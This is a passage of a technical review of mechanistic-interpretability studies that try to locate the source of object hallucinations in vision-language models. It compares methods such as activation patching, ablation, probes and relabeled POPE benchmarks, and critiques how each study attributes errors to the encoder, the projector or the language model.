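Activation patching takes three runs of the model. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, used it on questions about objects that are present, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" In the clean run, the model receives the original photograph. In the corrupted run, it receives the photograph with noise added, and the probability of "Yes" falls. In the patched run, it receives the noisy photograph again, but the researchers replace one internal state with the copy they saved from the clean run. The model computes everything that follows from this mixture. The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that returns:

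$$RR=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability of "Yes" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.3 with noise and 0.6 after patching, the recovery rate is 0.5.

In ablation, researchers instead start from a normal run and remove or reduce one component's contribution by setting its output to zero, replacing it with an average over many inputs, or scaling it down.

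Both methods give stronger evidence than correlation because the two runs differ at only one point. Replacing a vector that the model never uses would leave the answer unchanged, even if a probe could detect the lamp in it.

However, the result depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a component adds 2.3 to the score for "Yes" when there is a lamp and 1.7 when there isn't. Setting its output to zero lowers the score by about 2 in every photograph and turns many answers to "No", so the component looks like a major cause of false alarms. Replacing its output with the average, 2.0, shifts the score by only 0.3, and few answers change. Setting the output to zero measures the component's whole contribution, while using the average measures only the part that varies with the image.

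Redundancy can also make intervention results misleading. If two components carry the same evidence, ablating one may change nothing, while restoring one in a corrupted run may fully recover the original answer.

Neither method shows where an error began. If the encoder represents a vase with the patch tokens of a lamp, every later component that passes those tokens on will affect the false alarm, even though the error came from the encoder.

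### How evidence of a present object reaches the answer

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing (also called activation patching) from text-only models to BLIP, an early vision-language model, and found that the later layers mattered most. Li, Ye and colleagues traced the path in more detail in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, using questions about objects present in 500 COCO photographs.

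Each layer of these language models has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms it at each position. The researchers restored one part of one layer at a time, at one of seven groups of positions. These groups included the visual tokens over the object, the object's name in the question, and the last position.

In the early layers, most of the effect came from the visual tokens over the object. In the middle layers, restoring the attention output at the last position, where the model produces its answer, had a strong effect. Attention from that position to the object's name and visual tokens also rose sharply around layer 15 of 32. In the deeper layers, the information that determined the answer was mostly at the last position.

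Because every object was present, the experiment traces only the path to a correct "Yes". It can't separate components that carry evidence of a dog from components that favour "Yes" in general, and it doesn't show what happens during a false alarm. It also can't test the encoder or the projector, because restoring all the visual tokens as they enter the language model would give a recovery rate of 1 by construction, however good or bad the original features were.

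To check the location, Li, Ye and colleagues added outputs from influential layers to later ones. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on adversarial POPE from 78.96% to 85.17%, but accuracy reached only 78.46% when they used just the first ten layers and 80.42% with just the last ten. These results support the view that the middle layers matter. They are weaker evidence that the unmodified model loses visual information there, because Jing and colleagues report 85.13% for the same model without intervention. The 78.96% baseline is probably lower because answers were sampled at random, since the baseline accuracy on POPE's random split, 83.29%, matches the figure Ren and colleagues obtained that way. As with NoLan, part of the gain may come from making the answers less random.

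### Blocking attention between visual tokens

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested how well a language model compensates when the encoder's features get worse. They used LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and TinyLLaVA, which each pair CLIP ViT-L/14 with a different language model. The models had to identify 2,840 marked parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in 567 photographs. An image patch of fur is hard to recognize as an ear without the rest of the cat, so the task depends on exchanging information between patches.

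For each part, the researchers applied the logit lens to the visual tokens that covered it and took the best rank of the part's name among all the words in the vocabulary. They converted the rank to a score:

$$r=1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log|V|}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place. The larger models averaged roughly that or better.

Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the part's tokens and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, which means CLIP had normally combined the information already. Blocking it in both networks lowered them a lot. When they blocked it only in CLIP, the scores recovered to much nearer the normal level over the language model's layers, because the language model rebuilt much of the missing context from the other visual tokens.

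When Takishita and colleagues blocked only the last 6 of CLIP's 24 layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the language model recovered almost all of the lost performance. Blocking the last 18 did about as much damage as blocking all 24, so keeping the first 6 intact hardly helped. The loss that the language model couldn't make up therefore seems to come from blocking layers 7 to 18. Takishita and colleagues instead infer that the first 6 layers extract something the language model can't replace.

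The experiment shows why it is hard to name a single source. After the researchers blocked CLIP's last 6 layers, LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered nearly everything, but the 7-billion-parameter models did not. A researcher could blame the remaining errors on the smaller language model after comparing the language models, or on CLIP after restoring its attention, and would have evidence from an intervention either way.

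All the marked parts were in the photographs, so the scores don't show whether the language model recovered visual detail or guessed "ear" because the neighbouring tokens showed a cat. Guessing from context helps when the part is there, but it could also lead a model to report a lamp beside a sofa when there is no lamp.

### Two groups of components in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied patching to false alarms. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3 on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each. The models answered "Yes" to between 12.6% and 15.9% of the questions about absent objects.

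The researchers added enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. They then restored the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer one at a time and measured the indirect effect:

$$IE=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}},\qquad \Delta=\text{logit(correct answer)}-\text{logit(wrong answer)}$$

They scaled each part's effect by the total effect of the noise, then compared it between correct answers and false alarms. They expressed the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. Parts with $d$ above 0.3 formed the "visual grounding pathway", and parts with $d$ below −0.3 formed the "hallucination pathway". Each model had between 26 and 48 parts in the two pathways combined. Values of $d$ ranged from −0.89, near the middle of Llama-3.2-Vision, to +1.59, in a late layer of InternVL3-8B.

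Liu, Zhong and colleagues report the same layout across models, with the hallucination pathway in early layers and at both ends of the network, and the grounding pathway in middle and late layers. Their list of the strongest parts fits this layout only loosely. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the three strongest grounding parts are all in the first third of the network, and in Qwen3-VL the strongest is in the very first layer. The claim of a shared layout rests on a statistical test that found no significant difference between the models, which doesn't show that they agree. Layer-by-layer correlations between models ranged from −0.33 to +0.24.

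In every model, restoring a grounding part moved the scores, on average, towards the correct answer when the model had been right and towards the wrong answer when it had hallucinated. Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations occur because a language prior has taken over the parts that normally carry visual evidence, not because that evidence is missing or weak.

The method would produce much of this reversal whatever caused the hallucination. In a false alarm, the clean run ended in the wrong answer, so restoring a state from that run tends to bring the wrong answer back. If the encoder had encoded the vase as a lamp, the parts of the language model that accurately passed on its features would show the same reversal. The noise also enters after the encoder and the projector, so the experiment tests neither of them.

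The label "hallucination pathway" also fits poorly with what happens when its parts are restored. During false alarms, restoring one of them moved the scores slightly towards the correct answer, on average, in four of the five models. During correct answers, it moved the scores towards the wrong answer in all five. By this measure, the parts tend to oppose the model's answer, so the evidence that they drive hallucinations comes mainly from experiments that suppress them.

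To test this, Liu, Zhong and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the hallucination pathway and measured the effect on further questions from adversarial POPE. False alarms fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The miss rate can also be calculated from the published figures, assuming that half of the objects asked about are present. The table gives error rates in percent, before and after suppression.

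| Model | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | about 15 → 22 | 88.2 → 87.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | about 18 → 20 | 88.5 → 88.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | about 12 → 26 | 84.8 → 84.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | about 8 → 22 | 88.4 → 86.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | about 9 → 15 | 88.0 → 87.8 |

The models answered "No" more often whether or not the object was present, and misses rose by at least as much as false alarms fell. Scaling down randomly chosen parts did not have this effect in the three models where the researchers tried it, so the selected parts influence how readily a model says "Yes". But the result gives little reason to think that those parts cause models to hallucinate particular objects.

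A simple calculation shows how such a change can compensate for a weak encoder signal. Let the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" be

$$s=v+c,$$

where $v$ comes from the visual evidence and $c$ from everything else. Suppose the encoder cannot distinguish a slim vase from a small lamp and gives $v=-0.5$ for both, while $c$ is 0.8. Both scores are then 0.3, and the model answers "Yes" to both. Halving $c$ lowers both scores to −0.1. The false alarm about the vase disappears, but the model now misses the real lamp. An encoder that gave −2 for the vase and +1 for the lamp would correct the false alarm without creating a miss.

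The change inside the language model removed the hallucination even though the encoder had lost the distinction, so a successful fix there doesn't show that the language model was at fault. The same caution applies to NoLan's decoding gains, Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning of the language model, and the attention correction in *Encoded but Unused*. Counting false alarms and misses separately helps, because an intervention that only changes $c$ can't make the model better at telling the vase from the lamp.

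Liu, Zhong and colleagues also tried the suppression on AMBER, which covers objects, attributes and relations. It reduced false "Yes" answers about relations by 36% to 47% in three models, but had little effect on those about attributes in most models. They take this as a sign that different components cause different kinds of hallucination. The correct answer in this test was always "No", so any change that made "No" more likely would look like an improvement. The weak effect on attributes suggests, though, that the suppression isn't equally strong for every kind of question.

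### Attention to invented objects

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attention, Different Truths* that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image about as much when it named invented objects as when it named real ones. They were testing the common explanation that models hallucinate because they give too little attention to the image. They had the model describe 500 COCO photographs, used CHAIR to separate real objects from invented ones, and compared attention in layers 20 to 27, where words for objects draw most heavily on the image. For both real and invented objects, the attention also concentrated on particular regions.

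The contents of those regions differed. When the model named a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded the most attended visual tokens to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a mobile phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground whose tokens did not decode to "phone".

Attention is equal only in those layers. Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested the detector from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which uses the amount of attention to the image in layers 5 to 18. It found 72% of the hallucinated objects, and 65% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. About a fifth of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentions in such descriptions are invented, so random flagging would be right about 20% of the time, or 50% if the researchers tested equal numbers of real and invented objects. The amount of attention in earlier layers therefore seems to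 predict hallucination to some extent. The researchers' own detector, which checks whether the attended tokens decode to the object's name, did better. It found 80% of the hallucinated objects, and 79% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated.

To find out why the model attends to these regions, Wang, Yang and colleagues masked the most attended patches in the photograph and had the model describe it again. In some cases the invented object disappeared from the description. For example, the model stopped mentioning a bowl when they masked a round, ceramic-like area. They call this visual uncertainty. In other cases, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one, the model still mentioned the object, and its attention moved to tokens that decoded to objects that were in the photograph. They attribute these errors to a contextual prior, the expectation that a kitchen contains a microwave.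 In LLaVA-1.5-7B, errors from visual uncertainty were about twice as common as errors from the contextual prior.

In roughly two thirds of the cases, the error depended on something at a particular place in the photograph, which is evidence against explaining every hallucination by context alone. But this ratio does not show how many errors came from the encoder and how many from the language model, because masking the image changed the input to the encoder, the projector and the language model. If masking the vase removes the lamp from the description, the encoder may have represented the vase as a lamp, or it may have represented an ambiguous shape that the language model interpreted as a lamp because of the sofa.

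The classification can also mislabel errors in both directions. Any change to the image may change the wording of the description so that it happens to omit the invented object, and the error would then count as visual uncertainty. Masking equally large regions elsewhere would show how often this happens. If the ambiguous object covers more patches than the researchers masked, the unmasked patches may sustain the hallucination, and the error would count as contextual.

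### Errors that the prompt introduces

Sometimes the user's question contains the misleading information. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked models four questions about each of 3,000 COCO photographs. Three were about whether the image contained a particular object: one that was present, an absent one chosen at random, and an absent one that was plausible in the scene. The fourth assumed the plausible object was there, as in "What is the color of the chair?" when there is no chair. An answer to this question counted as correct only if the model rejected the assumption. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

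| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

Khayatan and colleagues treat the first two columns as a measure of vision and attribute the drop in the third to learned expectations about which objects go together. But random objects are easy to reject. Ruling out a statue on a baseball field takes very little visual detail, much less than seeing that a player has no cap.

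Errors in the labels may also lower the values in the third column, because objects that suit the scene are the most likely to be present despite being labelled absent. In one example, a detector first reported a baseball cap, a later check removed it, and the cap was then used as the plausible absent object.

The drop from the third column to the fourth is better evidence about the language model. Both questions concern the same object in the same photograph, so the encoder's output was the same for both. In at least 48.3% of the photographs (54.6% minus 6.3%), LLaVA-1.5 answered that the object was absent when asked directly, but answered as if it were present when the question assumed it was. Some of the direct answers may have been correct by chance, but weak visual features alone can't explain why the wording changed the answer.

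Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of the language model that produce such errors. They tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B on photographs in which each model had counted the objects correctly. They then asked the model to describe the objects but overstated their number by one to five, as in "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" when there were three.

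The researchers ablated attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, by replacing a head's output with its average. They ranked the heads by how often ablating each one switched the answer from the prompted number to the true one, then ablated the top 3 in Qwen2-VL and the top 10 in the other two models. The table gives the percentage of responses to misleading prompts.

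| Model | Repeats the prompted number | Gives the true number |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 → 1.4 | 45.7 → 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 → 3.2 | 37.7 → 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 → 10.2 | 30.5 → 70.9 |

Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced repetition by only 2 to 6 points. Ablating the selected heads also reduced repetition in a test with misleading colours, which the researchers had not used to select the heads. In LLaVA-OneVision, the share of responses that repeated the wrong colour fell from 99% to 5%.

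The heads' locations also suggest that the errors come from the language model. Many of the heads are in its first layer, where the words of the prompt have barely interacted with the image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different vision encoders, but both started from the same language model, Qwen2. They share 5 of their 10 most influential heads, including the top two in the same order. Two random sets of 10 from the language model's 784 heads would share 0.13 heads on average. Of the interventions described here, this one gives the clearest evidence that a mechanism producing errors belongs to the language model.

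The heads copy the wrong number from the prompt, but weak visual evidence made this error more likely. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but with more than four they repeated the prompt's wrong number in up to 80% to 90% of cases. The less probability a model had assigned to the true count when asked directly, the more often it repeated the wrong number. This correlation was moderate in Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37) and weak in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

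The ablation hardly changed accuracy on the ordinary questions about objects in POPE, which stayed at 89.3% in LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point in the other two models. The heads that copy false claims from a prompt therefore explain few of the errors on POPE, whose questions name an object without asserting that it is there.

### The output layer

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, trace object hallucinations to the very end of the language model. They took 500 COCO photographs from the models' training data, covered one object in each with a black patch, and asked whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "No" for only 49% of the covered objects. The researchers attribute this to training bias, because the model had seen the original photographs with the objects visible.

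To locate the bias, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes on unaltered photographs and tested them on the covered ones. Probes on the visual tokens were right in 100% of cases at first and 94.92% at the deepest layer, while the model's own answers were right in 80.79%. They concluded that the bias lies mainly in the output head, which the logit lens also uses.

This is a gap between a probe and an answer, not an intervention, and it doesn't isolate the output layer. That layer never reads the visual tokens directly. It receives only the vector $h$ at the last position, and its preference between the two answers is

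$$\text{logit(Yes)}-\text{logit(No)}=(w_{\text{Yes}}-w_{\text{No}})\cdot h,$$

where $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ are fixed vectors of weights. The evidence may have failed to reach the last position at all. The researchers also found high accuracy with probes on the text positions, but these probes averaged over several positions.

Even a successful probe on $h$ alone would not show which layers caused the error. The output layer uses the same direction for every object, so the earlier layers must convert the evidence about each object into that direction. If they fail to do so, a probe trained only for lamps can still correctly detect whether a lamp is present while the model's answer is wrong, even though the output layer is working normally.

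A second observation has the same weakness. While LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph with a remote control, the absent objects "TV" and "laptop" received higher scores than absent objects that rarely appear with remote controls. This is good evidence of an association between objects, but the scores depend on both the output weights and $h$, so the association may already have been in $h$.

Comparing models also gives no clear evidence that the hallucinations come from the language model. On the covered objects, enlarging LLaVA-1.5's language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters only raised the share of correct "No" answers from 49% to 51%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which processes images at higher resolution, reached 66.2%. Li, Zhou and colleagues themselves conclude that better visual perception matters more here than a larger language model, but LLaVA-NeXT was also trained on different data.

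They then retrained only the output layer, about 2% of the parameters, to make hallucinated phrases less likely, and reported fewer hallucinations in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Changing the output layer is therefore enough to prevent some of the errors, but the errors could still originate in earlier layers. If those layers associate remote controls with TVs, a retrained output layer can learn to lower the score for "TV" when $h$ indicates a remote control.

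## Why studies of the same question disagree

Two studies can blame different parts of a model for the same error, even if both measured everything correctly. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how. Suppose a vision-language model answers "Yes" when

$$s=b+w\,e>0,$$

where $b$ is the language prior, $e$ is the evidence from the image and $w$ is the weight the language model gives that evidence. The encoder and the projector determine $e$, and the language model determines $b$ and $w$. Negative evidence counts against the object.

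Suppose a living room has no lamp, and the model's prior for a lamp is +2.0, the visual evidence is −1.5 and the weight on that evidence is 1. The total is +0.5, so the model wrongly reports a lamp. A lower prior, stronger evidence against a lamp or a higher weight on that evidence could each correct the error.

| Change | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5 | Yes (wrong) |
| Stronger evidence, $e=-2.5$ | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 | No |
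| Weaker prior, $b=1.0$ | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | No |
| Larger weight, $w=1.5$ | 2.0 − 2.25 = −0.25 | No |

The same error can be fixed by improving the encoder or by weakening the language model's prior, so researchers could attribute it to whichever part they changed. But a successful fix to one part doesn't rule out that the other also contributed.

*Beyond Language Priors* and the NoLan paper disagree about why LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates on POPE, and they tested different changes to it. *Beyond Language Priors* changed the encoder and found an average accuracy of 82.2% with a smaller CLIP model and 86.4% with SigLIP, which it presents as causal evidence that poor visual features drive hallucination. The NoLan paper kept the encoder and subtracted the answer the model gives without the image, which also raised accuracy by several points.

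The simple model also shows that it can be arbitrary to say which quantity a repair has changed. Without the image, the score is just $b$, so NoLan's formula gives

$$(b+we)+\alpha\big[(b+we)-b\big]=b+(1+\alpha)\,we.$$

Ren and colleagues describe their method as suppressing the language prior, but here it multiplies the weight on the image evidence by $1+\alpha$. Dividing the expression by $1+\alpha$ doesn't change its sign, so the preferred answer is the same as if the prior had shrunk to $b/(1+\alpha)$. The evidence and its weight affect the score only through their product, so nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the encoder supplied weak evidence or the language model gave good evidence too little weight.

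### Similar answers with and without the image

Ren and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers were closer to its text-only answers than its right answers were, and attributed this to the language prior. In the simple model, weak evidence alone can produce the same pattern.

The logistic function converts these scores to a 62% probability of "Yes" with the image and 88% without it. The KL divergence between the two answers is about 0.22 nats. If the evidence is −5 instead of −1.5, the probability with the image falls to 5% and the divergence rises to about 1.84 nats. The model now answers correctly, even though the prior is still +2.0.

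In this example, the divergence is more sensitive to the evidence than to the prior. Strengthening the evidence to −2.5 corrects the answer and raises the divergence to 0.71. Weakening the prior to +1.0 also corrects the answer but raises the divergence only to 0.27. A low divergence on wrong answers therefore fits an encoder explanation at least as well as a language-prior explanation.

### Repairs that add up to more than 100%

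If several repairs can each correct the same error, the shares of errors they correct can add up to more than 100%. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such shares for four open models in *Perception or Reasoning?*, using 200 examples from each of 17 benchmarks.

To improve perception, one study had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna, describe the image without seeing the question, then gave the description to the model under test. To improve reasoning, it had the model under test describe the image and a stronger model answer from that description. On HallusionBench, better descriptions corrected 73% of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors and better reasoning corrected 55%. These add up to 128%, so some errors could be corrected either way.

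The published figures also determine the overlap. The two repairs together covered about 85% of the errors, which divide as follows:

| Repair that corrects the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Either one | about 43% |
| Only the better description | about 30% |
| Only the better reasoning | about 12% |
| Neither | about 15% |

For the largest group, there is no single answer to whether perception or reasoning was at fault. Yang and colleagues warn that their measure does not separate the errors by cause.

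The comparison also favours perception somewhat, because the perception repair had four attempts to correct each error and the reasoning repair had two. A perception error counted as corrected if the model succeeded with either of two descriptions, with or without the image. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of correcting an answer by luck, four attempts would correct 34% of the errors and two would correct 19%.

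In this experiment, as in Jing and colleagues' text test, the language model reads a description and doesn't have to interpret visual tokens, so "perception" covers more than the vision encoder. *Lost in Perception* (2026), which tests models on physics and geometry questions, assumes that a human caption removes all perceptual error and so gives an upper limit on reasoning performance. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) found exceptions in a test of learning visual concepts from a few examples. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 0.460 with a correct list of attributes and 0.530 with the images, and Gemma 4 12B scored 0.553 with the list and 0.610 with the images. Some models evidently use text less well than images, so replacing an image with text can create errors as well as remove them.

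*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns each failure of Qwen3-VL-8B to one stage and chooses a remedy to match. The model gets more visual tokens if it failed to see something, step-by-step reasoning if it failed to think, and an instruction to locate the object first if it failed to use what it saw. A single label is practical for choosing a remedy, but it would hide the fact that several remedies would correct an error like the imaginary lamp.

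### Five choices that affect the verdict

The main studies differ in which errors they examine, how they read out the evidence, which questions they include, which models they use and what they mean by "source".

| Study and part blamed | Errors | Readout | Questions | Model and encoder | Meaning of "source" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues: encoder | Visual details, such as direction and state | CLIP's summary vectors | Image pairs that CLIP confuses | Mainly LLaVA-1.5, frozen CLIP | Where the detail disappears |
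| Li, Koh and Du: often not the encoder | Mainly spatial relations | Answers of a complete model | All pairs | Mainly LLaVA-1.5, frozen CLIP | Where the detail disappears |
| Jing and colleagues: encoder and projector | Existence, attributes, relations | CLIP's choice between two captions | All | LLaVA, frozen CLIP | The part that fails on its own |
| Ren and colleagues: language model | Existence | CLIP similarity with a threshold | Only wrong answers | LLaVA-1.5, frozen CLIP | The bias that dominates the answer |
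| Shang and colleagues: projector | Existence | Detector attached to the encoder | Disagreements between detector and model | MiniGPT-v2, frozen encoder | The step after the last successful readout |
| Fu and colleagues: language model | Depth, matching points, style | Patch similarity, trained depth network | All | Vicuna with four frozen encoders | The part that leaves evidence unused |
| Veikherman and colleagues: use of the evidence | Colour, material, shape | Trained probe on visual tokens | Only wrong answers | LLaVA-1.6 with CLIP, Qwen2.5-VL with its own encoder | Whether the model encoded the evidence |
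| Liu, Zhong and colleagues: language model | Existence | Activation patching | False alarms compared with correct answers | Five models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 | Components that change the answer |

**The type of error** measured can reverse the conclusion, even within one study. Jing and colleagues ruled out the language model as the source because of their results on whether objects exist, but their results on relations would have supported the opposite conclusion. Suppressing the components that Liu, Zhong and colleagues had identified using existence questions had little effect on answers about attributes in most models. Veikherman and colleagues' estimate that most errors on colour, material and shape are utilization failures is therefore weak evidence of how often such failures cause a model to report an object that isn't there.

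**The choice of questions** explains much of the disagreement between Jing et al. and Ren et al., who both measured an accuracy of about 83% for CLIP. On all questions, that is worse than LLaVA's 87%. On only the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, LLaVA-1.5 scores zero by definition, so even random guessing would do much better.

**The readout** matters most when a study fails to find information in the encoder's features. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* tested whether probes could recover the number of blocks of each colour in an object from two views of it. Probes that averaged each view's patch features recovered all the counts for at most 3.5% of the objects, whichever encoder they used. A probe that could attend to individual patches did so for 61.7% with Qwen3.5-27B's encoder. That probe was trained on 800 objects and the averaging probes on only 100, so the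 type of probe may not explain the whole difference. Still, the averaging probes alone would have suggested that the encoders didn't record the counts.

Where a study takes its readout also affects its conclusion. Shang and colleagues attributed hallucinations to the projector based on a readout taken upstream of it, but only a readout taken downstream, such as Veikherman and colleagues', could have ruled the projector out.

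Even the same readout can support different explanations for different errors. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes LLaVA inventing a bench when some of its visual tokens already gave "bench" a high probability. The paper suggests the error may have begun in perception. The invented mobile phone in Wang, Yang and colleagues' example had no such support in the tokens that drew the most attention. A single model can make both kinds of error, so an average over many errors depends on how common each kind is in the test.

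**The model** tested can change the result even when everything else stays the same. On MME, a general benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that better reasoning corrected 70% of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors, while better descriptions corrected 55%. For Gemma-3-27B, better descriptions corrected more (79%, compared with 51% for better reasoning), and for Llama 4 Scout both corrected about the same share. These percentages may be based on few questions, since a model that answers 80% of 200 examples correctly makes only 40 errors.

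Wang, Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the simple model directly, since DO-Bench varies the visual evidence and the misleading context separately. They found that models differ in which change affects them more, as we would expect if $b$, $w$ and $e$ vary from model to model.

### Wrong labels in POPE

Some answers scored as errors on POPE are correct, because its answer key comes from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all 500 photographs and agree on new labels. Of the questions labelled "Yes", 9.3% named an object that was absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous among those labelled "No". For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had overlooked people behind glass.

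When POPE wrongly labels an absent object as present, it counts a correct "No" as a miss and a hallucination as a correct answer. When it wrongly labels a present object as absent, it counts a correct "Yes" as a hallucination. Most of the wrong labels are of the first kind, so they mainly inflate the number of misses.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. The table shows how many errors three of them made before and after the correction. Each split had 3,000 questions before the correction. Afterwards, the random split had 2,774 and the adversarial split had 2,684.

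| Model | Split | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | Random | 60 → 96 | 182 → 55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | Adversarial | 254 → 223 | 182 → 69 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Random | 20 → 42 | 275 → 87 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Adversarial | 103 → 92 | 275 → 108 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Random | 48 → 101 | 119 → 21 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Adversarial | 346 → 302 | 119 → 28 |

On the random split, LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, had three times as many misses as false alarms with the original labels, but it has more false alarms than misses with the corrected ones. At least 79 of its 182 apparent misses were correct answers, judging by how much its count of correct "No" answers rose.

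Neuhaus and Hein's labels cast doubt on the finding that LLaVA-1.5 mostly misses objects on this split, although they did not test that model. Of the 512 errors on which Ren and colleagues tested CLIP, about 418 were apparent misses. Up to 139 of these could be correct answers to questions with wrong labels, and up to 207 more could be ambiguous.

Wrong labels can make it look as if the language model ignored evidence from the encoder. Suppose a photograph shows parsley that COCO labels as broccoli. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answers that there is no broccoli, but POPE counts this as a miss. Parsley looks enough like broccoli for CLIP's similarity score to pass a low threshold, so CLIP is scored as correct. The encoder then appears to have detected an object that the language model overlooked, although CLIP was wrong and LLaVA-1.5 was right. A detector trained on COCO's annotations could produce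 the same misleading result, because it may have learned to call parsley broccoli.

*SpecLook* (2026) shows how many of a system's apparent errors can come from wrong labels. Its system answers some POPE questions after viewing the image once, and 234 of these answers were wrong according to the original labels. With corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions and 56 were still wrong. The share of label errors may be lower among errors in general, since a system like this is meant to look again when it is unsure. The system also scores how reliable its answers are, and in one set-up correcting the labels raised the AUC of that score from 0.805 to 0.896. Wrong labels can therefore make a predictor of hallucinations look worse than it is.

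Small differences between models are particularly unreliable. LLaVA-NeXT's average F1 score was 0.5 points higher with Llama as its language model than with Vicuna when scored on the original labels, but 1.3 points lower on the corrected ones. Many of the POPE gains reported for new encoders are no larger than this.

The label problem is smaller for false alarms on the adversarial split, where 2.2% of the "No" labels were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous. Relabeling reduced LLaVA-NeXT's false alarms there by only about an eighth, so most of them were real hallucinations.

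### The models behind the evidence

Most of the evidence about components comes from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, many of which use a frozen CLIP encoder that researchers can test on its own.

When developers train an encoder together with a language model, researchers usually have to rely on probes, interventions or the complete model's answers. A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing, so studies of newer models can more easily show that visual information went unused than that the encoder lost it. This may be part of the reason they so often attribute hallucinations to the language model.

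The results for newer open models mostly point to unused evidence. Veikherman and colleagues estimated a lower share of utilization failures for Qwen2.5-VL than for LLaVA-1.6, but it was still a clear majority. In the more recent block-counting study of Qwen3.5-27B, a probe on the projector's output recovered all the colour counts for 65.0% of the objects, but the model itself answered only 3.0% correctly.

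This comparison overstates how badly the language model uses the evidence, because the probe was trained on 800 labelled objects and the language model was not. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model on 800 examples of the task, leaving the encoder and the projector frozen, its accuracy rose to 68.6%, slightly above the probe's. The projector's output had therefore contained enough information, but the language model had not been trained to use it for this task. However, counting coloured blocks differs greatly from detecting a lamp, and the study did not test hallucinated objects.

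Larger models may also have different weaknesses from smaller ones in the same family. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, reasoning was the main limit for smaller Gemma 4 models. The 31-billion-parameter version scored 0.849 when the researchers supplied the correct attributes and 0.793 when they made the reasoning perfect, so perception limited it at least as much as reasoning did.

No published study appears to have traced hallucinations to individual components in a closed frontier model. Outside researchers can't run probes or activation patching without access to the model's internal states. Tong and colleagues attributed GPT-4V's errors on MMVP to its vision encoder, but they had only the model's answers as evidence. The block-counting study also relied only on answers when it tested GPT-5, Grok-4.20 and two Gemini 3 models.

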